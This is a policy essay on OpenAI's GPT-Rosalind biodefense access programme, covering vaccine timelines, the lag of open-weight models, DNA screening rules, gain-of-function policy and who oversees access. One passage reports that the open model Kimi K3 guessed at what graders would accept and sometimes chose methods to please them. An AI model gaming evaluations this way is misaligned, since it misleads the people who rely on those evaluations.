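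Vaccine design, the stage people most readily associate with AI, was already fast. Moderna settled on the sequence of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Nearly all the remaining time went on testing and production. CEPI is trying to do even the design work before an outbreak. Its *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* describes AI-designed antigens for H5N1 bird flu. Antigens are the part of a vaccine that the immune system learns to attack. With such designs ready, scientists could create a vaccine against a new strain within days. That work used AI models trained on immunological and structural data, so it is better evidence for the value of specialised design programs than for that of a language model.

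Paperwork looks like a more promising use for GPT-Rosalind. A trial cannot start until regulators accept its protocol, and *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* (Wairimu, 2026) describes a project in which CEPI and the health non-profit PATH assessed whether AI could speed up protocol drafting. The project began in late 2025, before GPT-Rosalind existed. CEPI's *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness* describes a planned "Pandemic Preparedness Engine" that would combine outbreak data, vaccine designs, trial results and regulatory submissions in one system. A language model could be a useful part of it.

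The physical stages are harder to shorten by thinking. Gavi's *From coffee pods to moths* reports that the bioreactor stage, in which living cells produce the vaccine material, can take up to two weeks. The Spanish company Algenex hopes to shorten it by growing the material in moth chrysalises. Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI's regional vaccine manufacturing strategy* says CEPI still has to speed up vaccine design, laboratory studies, clinical trials and manufacturing.

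Suppose reading, writing and analysis take up 20 of the 100 days, and nothing else can proceed while people do them. A model that halves this time brings the vaccine forward by 10 days. If cases double every 7 days, they would grow 2.7-fold in those 10 days. An infinitely fast model would save all 20 days, in which cases would grow 7-fold. These are large benefits for little money, but no model could bring the total below 80 days unless the trials or the factories also changed. And if people do the paperwork while the factory is growing the first batch, faster paperwork may save no time.

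### How long the lead lasts

How long defenders would keep the head start that OpenAI wants for them depends mostly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Users can often remove these models' trained refusals.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. The average gap in ability was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of the lag was about three months. The lag varies by field. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed lags of six to seven months in hacking and about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

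The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result for hacking. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open models from 2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders, and OpenAI would like to use it that way in biology. But AISI warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

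Nobody seems to have published a proper estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. The nearest evidence is *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio. Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on most of LatchBio's tests of drug research and biological data analysis. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so the lag was five or six months. Kimi K3's coding scores were close to those of much newer closed models, which suggests that open models lag further behind in biology than in programming.

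LatchBio also found that Kimi K3 spent much of its effort guessing what a grader would accept, and mentioned the evaluation in about 61 percent of its attempts. Sometimes it chose a method because that method gave the answer it expected the grader to accept. Such attempts tended to score lower. The company tested data analysis, not pathogen production, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what an attacker would gain.

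NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* gives a comparable figure for specialised biology programs. Boltz-1, an open-source competitor, appeared six months after AlphaFold 3.

A lag of four to seven months would be uncomfortably short for GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April 2026, so an open model of similar ability would arrive between late August and late November. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has only a little more biological knowledge than GPT-5.5, so by December 2026 an attacker may well have been able to download a model close to the one OpenAI gave its vetted users in June.

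The lag in biology could grow, because good data is scarce and companies own much of it. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that data gaps will widen the divide between open and proprietary biology models. RAND has proposed restricting some public data. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra, a member of the RAND team, suggests tiers of access so that only legitimate scientists could use the data most open to misuse. Restricting public data may slow down science.

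When open models catch up with one version of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI can give defenders the next, so defenders stay about five months ahead for as long as the best closed models keep improving. This lead is useful in a contest where the stronger tool wins, such as finding software flaws before a hacker does. It is much less useful if attackers need only a certain level of help. Once an open model reaches that level, a better model protects people only if defenders have already used it to build countermeasures.

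In five months, a team could write a better screening program, test it and give it to manufacturers. It could not take a new vaccine through trials in that time unless it worked twice as fast as developers did in 2020, and a new drug usually takes ten years or more. No one can finish a vaccine against an engineered disease before knowing what the disease is. Defenders will probably get most from a short lead if they use it for software, stored designs and plans that will still be useful when attackers catch up.

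### A case in which defenders were ready first

A study published in *Science* in October 2025 shows how a head start can work. Researchers led by a team at Microsoft found that the screening software that DNA manufacturers use missed some AI-designed proteins of concern. They told the software makers and government officials before telling the public. By the time the paper appeared, the software makers had improved their programs, which on average caught about 97 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to be harmful. The researchers also put the most sensitive data under controlled access.

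Cybersecurity researchers have disclosed flaws in this way for decades, and the example is encouraging for OpenAI's general approach. But the Microsoft team told defenders about a particular weakness, which they could fix by changing software they already had. OpenAI is lending defenders a general tool without knowing which weaknesses they will find or whether anyone can fix them quickly. The remaining 3 percent also shows that a good repair can be incomplete. A project that repeated the Microsoft team's success would be the strongest case for Rosalind Biodefense, and Fourth Eon's work on screening is the most likely candidate.

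### Defences that need little AI

Better screening software helps only if manufacturers use it. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA manufacturers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of a notorious pandemic virus. An existing program could have flagged the order, so the main problem in that case was that manufacturers did not use the available software properly. Governments could require screening. Starting to screen would help a manufacturer that checks nothing today far more than GPT-Rosalind would help one that already screens carefully.

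Better monitoring can save time, as faster vaccine development does. If cases double every 7 days, a system that detects a new disease when one person in 10,000 has caught it gives warning about 23 days earlier (7 × log₂10) than one that detects it at one in 1,000. That is slightly more time than an infinitely fast model would save in the vaccine example above. Wastewater testing and metagenomic sequencing can provide such warnings if enough towns and airports take part. AI could help to sort the results, but the sampling has to be funded first.

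Masks and clean air are even more effective in theory, because they slow the outbreak from the start. If cases double every 7 days and infected people pass the disease on after about 5 days, each of them infects about 1.6 others (2^(5/7)). Cutting transmission by 39 percent would stop the growth. Cutting it by 20 percent would lengthen the doubling time to about 13 days, so cases would grow about 230-fold in 100 days instead of 20,000-fold.

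These calculations overstate the benefit of clean air because they assume that the equipment is already installed in the places where people catch the disease. Filters in offices do little for families who infect each other at home, and masks work only if people wear them.

RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (2025) argues that the United States needs practical ways to keep critical functions going in any biological scenario, however severe. Storing respirators for the people who run power stations and water systems would be an obvious start. OpenAI's plan includes respirators and clean air, and GPT-Rosalind might help design a better filter material or plan a trial. But for most buildings, the obstacle is the cost of buying and fitting equipment that engineers already know how to make.

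Vaccine factories show the difference in scale most clearly. According to Pharma Manufacturing, CEPI's partnership with Samsung Biologics could provide up to 50 million doses during a pandemic. At two doses each, that would protect 25 million people, or about 0.3 percent of the world's population. CEPI has manufacturing partners on three continents, so this is only part of the supply, but everyone else would need doses from those partners or other manufacturers.

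### Where the money goes

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard, is the most thorough recent account of what the United States lacks in biodefence. It argues that AI, cheaper DNA and automated laboratories have put abilities once limited to state programmes within reach of many more people. The paper calls for making the country so hard to damage that an attack looks pointless, and its recommendations cover prevention, detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), response and recovery.

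AI is only a small part of what they propose for the stages after prevention. The chapters from detection onwards run to 87 pages. Only one section names AI in its title, and its five pages also cover data and response infrastructure. The rest covers subjects such as financing a national monitoring system, supply chains, manufacturing powers and cooperation with other countries. Shankar Sundaram, whose laboratory at Livermore is one of OpenAI's partners, contributed the work on a "national data foundry". He has early access to GPT-Rosalind but still seems to think the country needs more data as well as better models.

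Recent American decisions have worked against rapid defence. In August 2025, the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Amodei names mRNA vaccines as an early example of the rapid defence he hopes for, because scientists can redesign them for a new virus. The White House then proposed further cuts to preparedness in its 2027 budget request. A model that helps a team find a good vaccine candidate is much less useful without funding to test it.

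In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is enthusiastic about what AI could do, from spotting unusual patterns across human, animal and plant health records to determining whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. But the commission also thinks the United States has "woefully underinvested" in the capacity to evaluate the risks of AI in biology. That capacity would help settle whether programmes like OpenAI's do more good than harm.

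Other countries have similar needs. In its progress report on the 100 Days Mission, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS, 2026) set priorities for 2026 that included trial projects for new treatments, better coordination on diagnostics and continued investment in vaccines. Devex reports that CEPI is seeking $2.5 billion to address threats, including those made worse by AI.

Private investors have begun to fund some of this work. The biodefense start-up Valthos raised $30 million, and Red Queen Bio, which designs treatments against engineered threats, raised $15 million. Their most likely customers are government agencies, since few people will pay in advance to treat a disease that may never appear. OpenAI's free access lowers such companies' research costs, but they still need buyers. If a government promised to buy a fixed number of doses or respirators each year, these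 companies would have a reason to build factories, which would be useful whichever model had designed the product.

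## Who oversees the programme and keeps it defensive

Much of biology is dual-use, so a vaccine programme and a weapons programme may run the same experiment. Whoever oversees Rosalind Biodefense therefore has to judge the purpose of the work as well as its results. For now, OpenAI makes most of those judgements itself.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention allows

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons. The ban covers agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than particular germs. A health ministry or an army may keep a dangerous virus to test vaccines, but keeping the same virus for use as a weapon would break the treaty.

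This rule is easy to apply to a stockpile of biological weapons but hard to apply to research. The convention has no inspectors. Its members are supposed to send each other yearly declarations about their biodefense programmes, and many do not.

One aim named at OpenAI's launch shows the difficulty of keeping the work defensive. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wants to use GPT-Rosalind to sort enzyme variants for treatments, countermeasures and, in OpenAI's words, "emerging biothreat characterization". Characterizing a threat means working out what a pathogen or toxin can do, such as how ill it makes people and which drugs still work against it.

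Suppose doctors find bacteria that survive a common antibiotic because they make an enzyme that destroys it. A laboratory tests which other antibiotics the enzyme destroys, and hospitals need the answer immediately. The laboratory might then ask an AI model to rank variants of the enzyme not yet seen in nature, so that drug designers can prepare for the worst ones. That ranking could save lives, but it would also interest someone who wanted to cause an untreatable infection. If the laboratory made the worst variants to check the ranking, it would be creating a new threat.

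A sensible point for outside review is when the work moves from existing variants to ones that do not exist. The scientists' intentions are good throughout, so they cannot be used to decide where to stop. OpenAI's announcement does not specify whether the Johns Hopkins project is limited to existing variants.

### Why defensive work can alarm other states

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they arm themselves too. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Biology may well meet both conditions.

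The United States has already caused this kind of alarm. In September 2001, The New York Times revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how well it worked. American officials called the project defensive and legal, but some arms-control experts thought it broke the convention. The American government would probably have judged the same project much more harshly if Russia had run it.

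GPT-Rosalind could cause similar suspicion because access is exclusive. Livermore and Los Alamos, two of the national laboratories that work with OpenAI, also design nuclear weapons. A rival government can see that these laboratories have a biology model that answers questions the public version declines. It could decide that its own scientists need something comparable, even if it doesn't believe the laboratories are making biological weapons.

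OpenAI can reply that the programme is fairly open, because it welcomes applicants from any country, includes an international body (CEPI) among its first partners and comes with a promise to publish high-level findings. This should reassure allies, but it will do less to reassure a rival whose laboratories are unlikely to be admitted. Joint research might reassure a rival more, but American policy bans federal money for life-science research in "countries of concern", such as China.

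Openness also carries a risk, because detailed results about a threat can help an attacker. But OpenAI could disclose that a project exists, who runs it, what it is for and who reviews it, without disclosing the results. Publishing such a list for the government track would take little effort, although some agencies would want exemptions for classified work.

### The limit OpenAI set itself

In a footnote, OpenAI rules out designing, planning, optimising, conducting or troubleshooting dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined in Executive Order 14292 "or any successor U.S. government framework".

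President Trump signed that order on 5 May 2025. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin better at causing disease or spreading. The work must also be something that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful, weakening the protection a vaccine gives, and recreating an extinct agent.

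The order directed agencies to stop funding such research in countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend federally funded projects elsewhere until a permanent policy was ready. That policy was due within 120 days, by early September 2025. After the deadline passed, Reason (2025) quoted a critic who saw no practical reason for the delay.

The policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) widens the definition to include research that has "a substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes, even if nobody is seeking that outcome. The definition now also covers making animals and plants more vulnerable, as well as mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules.

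Federal agencies may not fund research that meets this definition. If a project could meet it, an independent board has to review the project first and confirm that it does not.

OpenAI referred to "any successor" framework, so its programme probably adopted the wider definition automatically. This is convenient for American partners, who can follow one rule for both their grants and the model. But a political decision in Washington can also change what a vaccine group in another country may ask GPT-Rosalind. If a later president narrowed the definition, OpenAI's limit might loosen too. The word "or" leaves it unclear whether the original definition would still apply.

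A larger gap is in how the policy treats computer work, which is most of what GPT-Rosalind does. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent. In the enzyme example, the government could pay for the ranking without the board's approval, but would have to look much harder at a plan to make the variants.

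OpenAI's limit may be stricter, since it rules out "designing" and "planning" such research, or it may not cover a design that nobody intends to make. OpenAI should say which in its terms, because partners who want to characterize threats are likely to need an answer early. The footnote also doesn't mention research that could *potentially* meet the definition. The independent board would review such a project if it were federally funded, but a privately funded one might be reviewed only by OpenAI.

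In another respect, OpenAI's limit reaches further than the government's, because OpenAI can impose it on any partner, whoever pays for the work. The federal policy works through funding, so a private company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow it. The U.S. government acknowledges that stopping all such research would take new legislation.

Jay Bhattacharya, who directs the National Institutes of Health (NIH), defended the policy on the principle that some research is too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Scientists had mixed reactions. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns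 Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), other experts said that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

These critics were addressing the federal policy, but OpenAI faces the same problem. If specialists can't predict whether an experiment counts as dangerous, a reviewer at an AI company will struggle too.

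The policy is only partly in operation. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the independent board and until 17 November to issue guidance, while research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form review committees. The earlier suspensions, which affect 40 projects, continue until an agency's guidance and the review system are in place. About half the projects relate to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

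### Who checks OpenAI

OpenAI sets the criteria for access, chooses the partners, decides what counts as misuse and sells the model. Few biosecurity researchers or former officials seem to have criticised Rosalind Biodefense by name for this. Axios reported the launch first, and some later coverage, such as OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches biodefense program*, mainly repeated what OpenAI was offering.

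The most direct criticism came from a financial journalist. The Miami Herald's *OpenAI's new AI offers defense against biological threats*, an article from the news site TheStreet, described "a private company writing the rules" for access to the most dangerous and most useful AI. The journalist objected that OpenAI had published neither its vetting standards nor a full list of approved partners. The same day, 3 June, OpenAI released a safety document with general criteria for applicants. These partly answer the complaint, but outsiders still can't tell how strictly OpenAI applies them.

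The same article mentions OpenAI's investments in two biodefense start-ups, Valthos and Red Queen Bio, which might want sponsored access or compete with companies that do. There is no evidence that OpenAI has favoured them. But a public funding body would normally keep anyone with such a financial interest out of the decision, and OpenAI could adopt the same rule.

OpenAI has partly answered these concerns. In 2025, it wrote that outside experts and governments were needed to "surface issues that no single organization could catch alone". It works with the American and British government institutes that test AI models. In its action plan, OpenAI promises independent evaluators continued access and gives priority to projects that are clearly defensive or for public benefit, small enough to evaluate, and subject to expert review.

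These commitments are useful, but they mostly concern the model and the partners' scientific work, and none of them makes an outsider responsible for checking admissions. An evaluator can measure GPT-Rosalind's capabilities without learning whether OpenAI admitted the wrong laboratory or turned away a good one.

The new federal system for risky research is a helpful comparison because it also requires someone to decide which scientists may do potentially dangerous work.

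| | Federal review of potentially dangerous research | OpenAI's review of access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The funding agency, after an independent board's recommendation | OpenAI |
| Conflicts of interest | Board members must confirm that they have none | OpenAI sells the model and has invested in biodefense companies |
| Spot checks | The board may audit up to 25% of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous each year | OpenAI monitors use; no outside audit of admissions announced |
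| Public reporting | Yearly report on the board's recommendations | High-level findings promised |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion | Narrower access or none |

The federal system is still mostly a plan, and the board may prove slow or timid. But OpenAI could adopt several of these features before any law requires them. For example, it could publish a yearly count of applications, rejections, suspensions and confirmed cases of misuse, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

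### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires a company to get permission before it releases a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) or gives selected users access to one. According to Legis1 (2026), the Congressional Research Service found in July that no single federal law enforces biosafety and biosecurity beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. A scientist who only asks a model about them does not need to register.

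California has gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. OpenAI therefore has to explain its rules to the public, although it still decides what those rules are.

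The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include biological weapons under the act's code of practice. The European Commission can fine these developers from August 2026. But the act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which could cover some government biodefense work. It also exempts models built and put into service solely for scientific research. OpenAI might argue that GPT-Rosalind qualifies, although that would be awkward to argue for a commercial product with most of GPT-5.5's general abilities.

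Neither American nor European law appears to set a standard for vetting the users of a restricted biology model. OpenAI has to obey sanctions and export controls, but those rules were written for other purposes and don't define when a university's security is good enough or when a project has moved too far from its approved aim.

Governments have done more about made-to-order DNA. On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced the federal framework for screening DNA orders, fifteen months after the deadline in Executive Order 14292. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious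 orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules, which also cover benchtop machines that print DNA in the laboratory, take full effect in October 2027.

This policy could provide an outside check on one kind of Rosalind Biodefense project. If Fourth Eon used GPT-Rosalind to improve its screening software and wanted certified suppliers to rely on it, NIST would have to test the software first. The government would then judge the finished software, even though OpenAI had chosen who could use the model to develop it.

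But like the policy on gain-of-function research, this one binds only people who take federal money, so a supplier that sells solely to private customers can ignore it. Nextgov reports that in June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make DNA screening and record-keeping mandatory. Such a law would bind DNA suppliers rather than the signers' own companies, though it would make those companies' models less dangerous.

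Two bills before Congress would close much of this gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) in January 2026. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue binding rules on the security of synthetic DNA. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, whoever the customer is. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

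Another bill, S. 3952, deals more directly with AI models. According to Legis1, it would establish standards and evaluation tools for AI and require an examination of safeguards against the use of AI for biological and other weapons. Better tests would help anyone check OpenAI's claims, but someone would still have to decide who should have access.

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would create duties for companies selling synthetic DNA of concern. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares American policy with efforts in the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. She argues that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. A government might use similar leverage over AI access by refusing to buy GPT-Rosalind for its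 own laboratories unless OpenAI accepted outside checks on everyone else who used it.

### Alternatives to company-run access

A government agency could decide which organisations qualify for access, and OpenAI would supply the model. The Select Agent Program already works roughly like this for pathogens, since scientists must pass a federal security check before they may handle those on its list.

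An agency could use criminal records and intelligence that no company has, which would help most against a genuine institution with a hidden purpose. Rejected applicants could also have a right of appeal. One agency could screen applicants for several companies, which matters more now that OpenAI has competition. In July 2026, Google DeepMind launched a "bioresilience" programme for governments and researchers (Axios, *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). If each company wrongly admits one dangerous applicant in ten, and their mistakes are independent, a dangerous applicant who tries two companies has a 19 percent chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9²).

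The main drawback of having the American government control access is delay. The White House missed its deadlines for both biosecurity policies by most of a year or more. OpenAI announced CEPI's access twelve days after the World Health Organization declared the Ebola emergency. A review that took 90 days, the federal board's target for ordinary cases, would have lasted until mid-August. The government might also refuse foreign scientists for diplomatic reasons, and its control would make the programme look more like a state weapons effort to a nervous rival. It would be judging applications for a model that its own defence laboratories use.

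An independent audit would leave OpenAI in charge of admissions but let an outsider examine its decisions afterwards. Suppose OpenAI approves 100 organisations and three of the approvals are serious mistakes. An auditor who examines 25 at random, and recognises every mistake among them, has about a 58 percent chance of finding at least one:

1 − (75 × 74 × 73) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.58.

That is far from certain, but OpenAI would know that careless approvals were fairly likely to be discovered. The auditor could also review rejections, which people outside the company have little chance to question today. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, which shows that outsiders can find faults in time for OpenAI to fix them.

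An audit works only if the auditor can see confidential applications and publish unwelcome conclusions. Drug companies and defence laboratories may object to sharing their applications, and OpenAI may dislike having such conclusions published. Still, an audit would be quick to set up and would not delay anyone's access, so it seems the best of the alternatives to try first.

Developers could instead leave the biological data most open to misuse out of training, or the institutions that hold it could restrict it, as RAND has proposed. A stolen account would then matter less, because the model would contain less of the relevant knowledge. But GPT-Rosalind-5.5 improved on one of OpenAI's risk tests without special training in virology, which is a discouraging sign for this approach. Data limits probably suit specialised design programs better, since those depend more on particular biological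 datasets. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat biological data, specialised biology tools and general-purpose models as separate problems of governance, which seems right. Any limit strict enough to weaken the models attackers use could also weaken those used to design vaccines.

A slower public release would give defenders a strong model before the public gets a comparable one. OpenAI did nearly the opposite in 2026, when the public got GPT-5.5 about six weeks before vetted users got GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Defenders would have had a head start if they had received GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals six months before the public.

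That delay would have cost OpenAI sales and kept a useful product from millions of people who had no interest in pathogens. OpenAI could reduce both problems by delaying only the model's advanced biology answers, much as Anthropic blocked most biology questions on Claude Fable 5. A delay by one company also achieves little if competitors release similar models in the meantime. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for governments to set up a standards body for frontier AI, and such a body could set a common waiting period. Without a common period, each company has a commercial reason to keep its own delay short.
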